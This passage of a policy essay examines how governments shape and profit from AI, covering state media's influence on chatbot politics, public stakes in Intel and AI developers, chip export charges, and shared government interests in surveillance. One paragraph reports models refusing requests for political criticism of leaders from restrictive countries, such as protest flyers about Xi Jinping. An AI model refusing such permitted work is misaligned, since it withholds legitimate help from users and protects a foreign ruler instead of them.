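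The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

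Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared such models' answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance.

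The last study covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and an AI model judged the answers. People may also write about their own country differently for reasons unrelated to the state. The training experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the difference in commercial models is due to state media.

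Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated parts of the work using models from 2026. Answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. The newer models also reproduced phrases from state media more often than the older ones did.

Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintended. Governments that control their media were doing so long before chatbots existed, mainly to influence their own citizens. But now that officials can see the effect, they have a reason to publish more text for models to learn from.

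Censorship laws may also affect answers in countries where they don't apply. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models from American companies and DeepSeek. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Trump.

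Refusing such a request might protect a user who could go to prison for the flyer. An Australian user faces no such danger, so the law then protects a foreign ruler without protecting the user. Developers can avoid this, since two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests, though there were few requests about each leader.

The people who build a model influence its politics too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how positive its own description was. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, while American models answering in English were more positive about Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese human rights activists.

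American models also differed from each other. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to people who stood for national sovereignty. Both companies were subject to the same federal law, so the government can't be the whole explanation. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, and their list of people contains too many Westerners and too few Africans.

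They concluded that neutrality depends on culture and ideology, and that attempts to enforce it are open to political abuse. This supports the objection to the American order, although they published their results nine months before Trump signed it.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

Governments also measure models' political bias, and they have a stake in the results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The center found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese state narratives as the American ones.

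The Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Its evaluators also chose the narratives and decided which answers were misleading. The comparison had no matching test for narratives that suit the American government.

Independent studies have found differences in the same direction. DeepSeek refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions, while GPT-4o refused none. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Neither result confirms the factor of four, because the researchers measured refusals, errors and favourable language rather than repeated state narratives.

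These researchers have interests too. Pan and Xu disclosed shares in Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, and Messing took a job at Google DeepMind after a journal accepted the study of state media. But they published their data, so a sceptic can check the work without trusting them. A government that tests a competitor's models could publish its data too.

### Whom the rules protect

Many content rules clearly protect people. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to keep sexually explicit images from children. The EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It is easy to see whom each of these rules protects, and politicians gain little from them beyond credit for passing them.

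China's ban on harming the nation's image fails the test because it protects only a reputation. The country's rules on discrimination and obscenity pass. The rules on unity and stability could protect people from violence, but the audits show that models also withhold basic facts about people the government has imprisoned.

Citizens benefit if the models that agencies use are accurate, and nothing in the American order forbids a model to criticise the president. The order's neutrality principle is more doubtful because the only idea it names, DEI, is one that the president's opponents tend to support. If a later president replaced DEI with Christian nationalism in the same sentence, many of the order's supporters would call it censorship. California's rule on suicide, by contrast, would work the same way under either party.

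Rules against discrimination show that the test can't settle every dispute. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, in which he criticised a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems because it might force models to produce false results. Colorado's legislators wanted to protect people who apply for jobs, loans and housing. Both sides could say they were protecting the public, but they disagreed about which answers were accurate and fair.

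Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments should require developers to disclose the choices that shape a model's politics, and should keep a few companies from dominating the market, instead of enforcing neutrality. Officials would then not have to decide which views are neutral. But disclosure helps people only if they can switch to another model, and China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

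## Governments as shareholders and funders of the AI they regulate

A government's interest in what chatbots say about it is mostly political. Some governments have also invested in the AI companies they regulate, so they can profit from lenient rules much as the companies do.

The conflict of interest depends on how the government receives the money. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which gives it a reason to go easy on any profitable industry. But it has little tax reason to favour one developer, because if customers move to a competitor, it can tax the competitor instead. Owning shares in a developer does give a government a reason to favour that company, because the shares gain value when the company succeeds. If the government passes dividends on to households, it also has a political motive, because people may vote against rules that would shrink their payments.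 With a charge on exports, the government receives money for approving sales it might otherwise forbid on security grounds. A government may also protect a national champion, a company it backs against foreign competitors, without owning any of it, because the company's failure would be embarrassing.

### The American stake in Intel

The chipmaker Intel had won federal grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and under a programme for secure military chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion of unpaid grants into shares. Under the terms Intel announced, the government would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company. The government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters.

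These limits restrain the government as a shareholder, but it had put pressure on Intel without needing shares. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board recorded in its minutes that the proposed terms were unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder is now suing the board and the department, alleging extortion, and the court will hold a hearing on 10 December 2026. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release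 of the grants.

The government's Intel shares have gained value on paper. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values them at about $61 billion when Intel's price peaked on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November, which is still 2.75 times what the government paid. In July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months," although the paper gain had peaked at about $52 billion. CTech reports that he had earlier posted an AI-generated image of himself looking at a chart of Intel's stock. A president who treats a share price as a personal success has a reason to protect it, even if it matters little to the federal budget.

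That post celebrated a rise in Intel's shares after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest $5 billion in the company. Nvidia needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced chips to China. There is no public evidence that Nvidia invested to please the department, but the government was deciding on licences for a company whose investment had just raised the value of the government's Intel shares.

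### Talks about shares in AI developers

The administration has also taken minority stakes in nine quantum computing firms under the CHIPS Act, according to Quartz.

The idea of government stakes in AI developers came from the industry. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Sam Altman first proposed it to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that it and other leading American developers each give 5 percent of their shares to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised by CTV News. The model was Alaska's fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were still very preliminary, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Congress does not seem to have passed one.

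A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders filed in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in voting shares. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reports. The payments would total about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of the fund. Many AI companies spend their profits instead of paying them out, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". Altman told Sanders that he could not support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026), and Congress has not passed the bill.

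The administration was using its regulatory powers on the same companies during these talks. OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model in June at the administration's request. That month's export order affected Anthropic, which was reportedly not discussing equity with the government. Mueller suggested that such orders could become a step towards public stakes. If so, the danger would include harsher rules for companies that keep their shares, as well as softer rules for those that give them up.

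### A charge on chip sales to China

In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. He had asked for 20 percent. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) quotes him as telling Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it, according to Fortune (2025).

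That December, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent share of the sales. TechInformed reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 performs almost six times as well as the H20. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its share through an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026, citing national security, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026).

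A 25 percent charge does not make a dangerous chip safer. Officials could answer that every export limit involves a trade-off, and that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be right, but the government collects the charge only if it approves the sale.

So far the sums are small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even if the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. China's government has its own industry to protect and has restricted imports of the H200. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

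### Public money in other countries

Gulf governments own stakes in several American AI developers through state investment funds. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. A company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, paid about $500 million for non-voting Anthropic shares in 2024. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026.

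Gulf governments do not write the main rules for American AI developers, so they have few chances to relax them. The greater risk is that a developer hoping for more Gulf money will avoid offending the people who control it. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the company would find it hard to stay at the frontier without it.

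China's government invests on a larger scale. The third phase of its national chip fund began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and a national AI fund followed in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The government also uses special shares that are worth little but give it influence. In 2021 a state-owned investor bought 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and received a seat on its board, and so a vote, which the Intel deal did not give the American government. One of the investor's backers is a fund established by the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that registers chatbots. ByteDance runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

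France's public investment bank became a shareholder in Mistral in June 2023, when it joined the company's €105 million first funding round. Five months later, French diplomats were arguing against tighter limits on companies like Mistral in the AI Act. The bank's share of the round was too small to explain France's position, and the wish for a national champion explains it better. The European Union has since announced €20 billion for very large AI computing centres. It is also paying about €20 million towards OpenEuroLLM, a family of open models for European languages. South Korea has set aside roughly 530 billion won, about $380 million, for teams competing to build national models. India approved 104 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for its AI programme in 2024.

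A state that builds a model has to follow its own rules for developers. Abu Dhabi promised $300 million in 2024 to a foundation that supports its Falcon models. Switzerland has spent far less on Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The wider research programme received 20 million Swiss francs, plus time on a public supercomputer. The Swiss team published the model, its training data and its methods, so outsiders can look for bias in favour of the Swiss government. Abu Dhabi has published Falcon's models but only part of their training data.

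### What a 5 percent holding could change

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in early 2026, which makes a 5 percent holding worth $42.6 billion. If a safety rule cut that valuation by a tenth, shareholders would lose $85.2 billion in total. The government's share of that loss would be $4.26 billion, or about five hours of federal spending.

Most of the lost value might go to OpenAI's competitors and customers, so suppose that the rule's real cost to society is only $8 billion. A regulator without shares should then adopt the rule if it averts more than $8 billion of harm. A regulator that also counted the government's loss as a shareholder would ask for more:

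| Government's holding | Value of the holding | Loss from the rule | Harm the rule must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $8 billion |
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion | $50.6 billion |

Now suppose the rule makes a trillion-dollar disaster less likely. If it lowers the chance by two percentage points, it averts $20 billion of harm on average, and the government would adopt it even with a 5 percent holding. If it lowers the chance by one point, it averts $10 billion, and the government would adopt it without the holding but reject it with the holding. With a 50 percent holding, the government would reject a rule that lowered the chance by five points.

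A 5 percent stake therefore matters mainly in close cases, but other biases can make more cases close. If half the victims lived abroad and the government ignored them, it would count only $10 billion of the harm averted by the two-point rule, and the 5 percent stake would be enough to make it reject the rule.

Owning shares also gives a government some reason for caution, because a disaster could wipe out the company. This reason is weak in the example, where lowering the chance of losing $42.6 billion by two percentage points saves the government $0.85 billion on average, a fifth of the $4.26 billion the rule costs it. But the calculation assumes that the government acts as a single decision-maker that carefully weighs its gains and losses, and the official who runs the fund may care much more about losing $4.26 billion than the government as a whole does.

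### The dispute over public shares

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, told NOTUS that a government that was both shareholder and regulator would have "substantial conflicts of interest". Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that such a government would also rescue a failing developer to save its investment. American Action Forum's *AI* objects that government directors on the boards of several developers would represent the same owner and so would have little reason to want the companies to compete. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, fears that public ownership would lead to a "central government AI" that could monitor Americans and rewrite history (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

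Sanders argues that the public should, in fairness, share AI developers' profits, because the developers built their models on other people's knowledge without paying for it. He also wants the government's shares to carry votes, so that it can block decisions that harm people. Other supporters of public stakes prefer shares without votes, managed by people who don't answer to ministers.

Removing the votes from a government's shares protects the company from political orders, but the government still has an interest in the share price. It also loses the power to stop a dangerous product from inside the company, which was half of Sanders's case. Arm's-length management helps more if the managers may sell the shares. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund with diversified investments in AI companies and the businesses that use AI. A fund that received shares in a developer and soon exchanged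 most of them for such a mixture would have little reason to protect that developer, though it would miss some of the gains if the developer kept growing. Norway's oil fund goes further and invests only abroad, mostly in companies that Norway doesn't regulate.

A tax on AI profits could also share the gains without tying the government's money to one company's shares, but the government would still have an interest in the industry's profits.

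### Evidence from other state-owned firms

The United States has previously regulated a company it partly owned. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60 percent of the company, and it lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to Fortune (2025). While the government held shares, GM failed to recall older cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The recall began in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares. The timing looks suspicious, but ownership may not explain why the federal safety agency decided against a formal investigation in 2010, when the government was a shareholder, because the agency had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of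 GM.

Larger comparisons give clearer evidence of leniency towards publicly owned facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private ownership among about 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities in the United States. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and regulators were 20 percent less likely to fine them for it. Public water utilities committed 14 percent more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act than private ones, and regulators were 3 percent less likely to take formal action against those that broke it.

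Most of these plants and utilities belonged to cities or other local bodies, not to the agencies that regulated them, so regulators protecting their own investments can't be the main reason for the leniency. Konisky and Teodoro suggest that fines work less well on public bodies, which can pass the cost on to taxpayers or appeal to politicians.

Government shares in telecoms companies are a closer parallel to government shares in an AI company. In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003, when many governments still owned shares in their former telephone monopolies. New competitors had to pay the former monopoly to connect calls, at a price the regulator controlled. The price tended to be higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, which helped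 the state's company at its competitors' expense. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

Fifteen countries are a small sample, and those that kept their shares may have differed in other ways. A high connection charge also does less harm than a weak safety rule. But the United States has little of the independence that seems to have helped in Europe. The Commerce Department negotiated the Intel deal, licenses chip exports and houses the centre that tests AI models, and the same cabinet secretary oversees all three.

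## Whether governments share interests that conflict with humanity's

The American government gains when Intel's share price rises, but the Chinese and Brazilian governments don't. If most governments' stakes in AI differ like this, an international body might judge more fairly than any of its members, because each member would resist rules that favoured the others. This hope is part of the appeal of letting sovereign states negotiate AI values together, but it fails if governments also share a bias.

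Suppose people who knew all the facts would choose surveillance rules with a strictness of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A particular government prefers a strictness of

70 + b + e

where b is a bias that all governments share and e is a bias of its own. Let b be −15, and let e average zero across governments with a standard deviation of 20. The average preference of 100 governments will then usually fall within 4 points of 55. Their separate biases nearly cancel out, but the shared bias stays at −15 however many governments join.

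Many international negotiations also require everyone's consent, which can pull the result below the average. If the separate biases follow a bell curve, the most permissive of the 100 governments will typically want a strictness of about 5, and would want only about 20 even if governments had no shared bias. One reluctant government may be enough to weaken a treaty, so a weak treaty is poor evidence that governments share an interest that conflicts with their people's.

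### Bull, Pogge and Vaubel on what governments have in common

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, described one such interest in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states form a kind of society with no ruler, based on a bargain that each government recognises the others' authority at home. Bull thought this implied a "conspiracy of silence" among governments about the rights and duties of their citizens. A government has less authority if outsiders may defend its citizens' rights, and it can't count on its citizens' loyalty if they owe a duty to some cause beyond the state.

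Bull valued the state system for the order it provides and did not call for its end. He also accepted that asylum and declarations of human rights partly offset the silence. In *Taming the Anarchical Society*, Hall (2012) calls Bull's book a classic but doubts that its theory still stands up to scrutiny. The point about recognition could hold even if the rest of the theory does not.

Thomas Pogge's work on the debts of dictators describes how rulers profit financially from international recognition. In Pogge (2006), *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, a talk on global inequality, he named four "international privileges": borrowing, treaties, arms and resources. Under the resource privilege, a group that overpowers an elected government can sell the country's oil, and courts and police around the world will protect the buyer's ownership. By contrast, someone who buys goods from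 thieves who overpowered a warehouse's guards doesn't become the lawful owner. The prospect of oil income also gives plotters a reason to attempt a coup.

Pogge argues that wealthy states keep these rules because the rules secure them raw materials and profitable loans. But drivers in those states also benefit from cheap oil, so a government that buys it may be serving its own citizens at the expense of another country's. Only in the country that sells the oil do the government's interests clearly conflict with those of its own citizens.

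The economist Roland Vaubel expected governments to collude more generally. His paper *A public choice approach to international organization* (1986) applied public choice theory, which treats politicians as self-interested, to bodies such as the UN. He found in them "a systematic built-in tendency toward collusion at the expense of the citizens", which he did not blame on a lack of virtue among politicians. He feared collusion between countries, whereas Brennan and Buchanan had feared it between rival parties. For example, a government that spies heavily on businesses may lose them to a neighbouring country. If both governments agree to spy equally, businesses can't reduce the spying by moving there.

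Vaubel added that international organisation is not undesirable in general. The cooperation he considered clearly good was removing barriers to trade and investment, which suggests how much he trusted markets. His theory gives a reason to expect collusion but can't show where it occurs.

### A test for a class interest

A class interest of governments is one that they share because they govern and that can run against the interests of the people they govern. An interest counts only if it meets three conditions:

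1. Governments have it because they govern, and not because of their wealth, weapons or location.
2. Rival governments and different kinds of regime have it.
3. Pursuing it harms the people they govern.

Keeping power is a better candidate for an interest that governments share and that conflicts with humanity's than preventing epidemics or gaining territory. Whoever governs has an interest in keeping power, and it can harm people who want to replace the government. Nearly every government wants to prevent epidemics, but its people want that too. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, but each government's gain would be the other's loss, so they are rivals there and don't share an interest.

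Harm is the hardest condition to establish for AI surveillance, because the same camera can identify a burglar or a protester, and most people want burglars caught. Knowing what prompts a government to buy the technology and what happens afterwards helps in judging whether it does harm.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched reports of local unrest in China with local police purchases of facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, the study covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

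Police purchases of facial recognition software rose only a little just before an episode of unrest and much more in the following quarter. This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. The economists therefore looked at unrest that local weather had made more likely, because weather has no obvious influence on police contracts except through protest, and they found similar results. Police in places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which suggests they were actually using the software.

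Measuring the effect on protest was harder, because police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how different places responded to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. That weather led to less unrest where the police had already built up more facial recognition. AI owned by other parts of local government made no such difference, so it is unlikely that these places were calmer only because they were richer or better equipped.

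The suppliers also gained. The researchers followed companies after their first police contract in an area with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies were producing about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the new software was for ordinary commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

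This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that companies will restrain governments, because police who wanted control and companies that wanted sales helped each other. In Olson's account, a ruler's broad stake in the economy gives him a reason to treat people well, but here the economic benefit came partly from making protest harder.

The economists inferred a political motive from the timing of contracts, but police who buy cameras after a riot may want to prevent injuries as well as protect officials. The economists also don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. But many Chinese citizens have few ways besides protest to press a grievance, so a tool that reduces protest probably harms some of them even if it also prevents violence.

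### Surveillance in other countries

Evidence that rival governments share an interest has to come from more than one country. The best-known count of countries using AI surveillance is Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2019. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, despite the rivalry between their governments.

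Feldstein counted countries that had the technology, regardless of how they used it. A country could make the list because a city monitors traffic jams or because police track a minority, and rich democracies buy more technology of most kinds. His counts therefore show that governments of every type want the technology, but not that they all want to use it against opponents. The data are also seven years old, and police use has spread since then, as the new British vans show.

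Some elected governments turn surveillance against peaceful opposition. Hungary's 2025 rules on facial recognition at banned Pride marches are an example in the EU, and the Church Committee found extensive domestic spying on American activists long before AI. Such cases are less common where courts and newspapers can expose them, but the temptation may be no weaker there, since officials may hold back only because they would be caught.

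### The UN cybercrime convention

If governments share an interest in police powers, they should agree on them fairly easily. Russia led the campaign for a UN convention against cybercrime, and in 2019 the United States and most European governments voted against starting the talks. But the General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

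Members must criminalise hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. They must also give their police powers to collect electronic data and help each other gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves computers.

This broad definition drew most of the criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and others warned that some countries punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the government with long sentences, and could ask other members for evidence in those cases. Defenders reply that criminals often keep evidence in another country, so police need foreign help to pursue ransomware gangs and rescue abused children. They add that a government may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone's political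 opinions, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law.

These safeguards protect people only when the government that receives the request wants to use them. A democracy may well refuse to help jail a foreign journalist, but two governments that both imprison their critics have no reason to refuse each other, and the critics may never learn of the exchange. This is close to the silence that Bull described, except that here governments would also help each other.

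Many governments in the negotiations wanted new police powers, but most of those that voted also wanted a written limit on them, so they weren't simply colluding. In August 2024, Iran asked to remove a clause that forbids reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights. The request failed by 102 votes to 23.

### Treaties that limit governments

Governments have accepted much firmer limits elsewhere. By July 2023, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States and Russia, had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. This is evidence that rivals can give up weapons, but we can learn little from it about whether governments share interests that conflict with those of the people they govern. A government can sign such a treaty for its own protection, because its army is safer when its enemies have no nerve gas.

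Human-rights treaties are stronger counter-evidence because they protect people from their own governments. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone in a member country can take its government to a court in Strasbourg. In "The Origins of Human Rights Regimes" (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik asked why governments accepted this arrangement after the Second World War. He found that new democracies had pushed hardest for binding commitments, while some established democracies, including Britain, resisted them. He argued that leaders of new democracies feared a return to dictatorship and wanted to constrain their successors.

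On this account, wanting to keep power can lead a government to limit that power. A ruling party that fears what its opponents would do with facial recognition has a reason to restrict the technology while it is in office. It has less reason to do so if it expects to govern forever, which may be why treaties that limit government power are weaker among autocracies.

The EU's ban on social scoring also restricts governments. In the European Commission's first draft, the ban applied only to public authorities, and lawmakers later extended it to companies. European governments probably gave up little by agreeing, and they kept their exemption for national security. Still, the first draft suggests that officials cared about more than their own power, since they had no need to start by banning social scoring by governments.

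### The votes on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the clearest test of whether governments side with one another on AI. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly voted on resolutions calling for more work on the issue. Computer Weekly listed the countries that voted against the 2023 resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre listed those that voted against in the full Assembly in 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* listed those that did so in December 2025.

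| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Governments against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026, 163 states again voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

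The opponents in 2025 included bitter enemies and both elected and unelected governments, so their position crosses the usual political lines. But the great majority of governments voted the other way, so a state doesn't have this interest just because it governs. The opponents also have different reasons for their position. In 2024 Ukraine abstained along with China and Iran, as did Poland and the three Baltic states, which worry about a Russian attack.

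American policy also changed faster than any permanent interest of the state could have, and the main difference between 2024 and 2025 was a new president. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, calling it a step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

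Another vote in December 2025 shows more clearly how owning a weapon affects a government's position. The Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States opposed the resolution even though its own rules already forbade letting a machine launch missiles. This suggests that governments with nuclear weapons dislike outside rules on them, even when they agree with the substance. Most governments have no nuclear weapons, so only a few share this interest.

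Governments in the majority don't deserve too much credit, because their position may serve their own interests as well as humanity's. The resolutions are not binding, and a state that can't afford autonomous weapons loses little by restricting them and gains some protection from stronger neighbours.

### How a few governments blocked the majority in Geneva

Binding rules have proved much harder to obtain. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed starting negotiations on limits at a conference in November.

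That proposal failed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day over the EU's right to speak, and then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, says Russia also insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

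The votes show that governments as a group do want to limit AI weapons, although this result alone might suggest otherwise. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that a single country can block agreement under the consensus rule. The problem is therefore more like the earlier example of the most permissive government than a bias that all governments share.

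The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and Rauf thinks those most committed to one are increasingly prepared to. Governments did this in the 1990s to ban landmines, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. The landmine ban still has wide support, and in December 2025 the Assembly backed it by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. But several members were reportedly planning to leave it, and Russia, the United States and China never joined. A treaty without the main military powers can make a weapon less acceptable, but it can't stop those powers from building it.

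### Which subjects pass the test

Surveillance of political opponents comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Any government can use it to stay in power, governments that are rivals or very different from each other buy the tools, and the people watched lose some of their ability to object. The evidence for harm is strongest in China and much patchier in democracies. Surveillance for ordinary policing is a weaker case, since victims of crime may want more of it than civil-liberties groups do.

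Governments probably also share an interest in keeping their security services secret, and this conflicts with humanity's interests. AI laws in the EU, South Korea and the United States contain similar exemptions for these services, which make it harder for citizens to discover mistakes and abuses. Flattering answers from chatbots are probably another such interest, since any government might like them. China can require them by law and the American government mostly can't, but that is because of what courts allow, not because American officials would like them less.

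Most governments want limits on autonomous weapons, so these weapons are not a shared interest that conflicts with humanity's. Competition over chips and national champions isn't a shared interest either, because one country's success is often another's loss. People still suffer from these rivalries, sometimes terribly, but a government that feels threatened by a rival's weapons has a reason to argue for limits on them.

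So an international body would correct some biases much better than others. Governments that distrust each other could reasonably agree that AI models must not help anyone make a biological weapon, because such weapons threaten all of them and their citizens. They would be poor judges of whether a model should help the police identify the organisers of a peaceful march, or help the organisers avoid being identified. Adding another hundred governments to that decision would bring in more knowledge and national viewpoints, but none of the marchers would be taking part.

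## Whether elections correct governments' conflicts of interest

Marchers who have no say in an international negotiation on surveillance may still be able to vote against their own government. An official with a stake in AI might therefore hold back from acting on it for fear of losing office. If so, elections give governments the right to decide and also provide the further difference from companies needed to answer the parity argument, since the public can't vote out a chief executive.

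### How the fear of losing office works

John Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, modelled how voters can restrain elected officials. He assumed that politicians pursue their own interests once elected, whatever they promised, so sensible voters ignore promises and ask what the incumbent has done for them lately.

In the model, an official first learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions, and they re-elect the official if it reaches a level they have set. The official makes just enough effort to reach that level. If conditions are so bad that this would take more effort than the office is worth, the official does nothing and loses the election. Officials therefore make little effort if the standard is low and have no reason to make any if it is very high.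 In Ferejohn's simplest example, the official makes no effort half the time even under the best standard.

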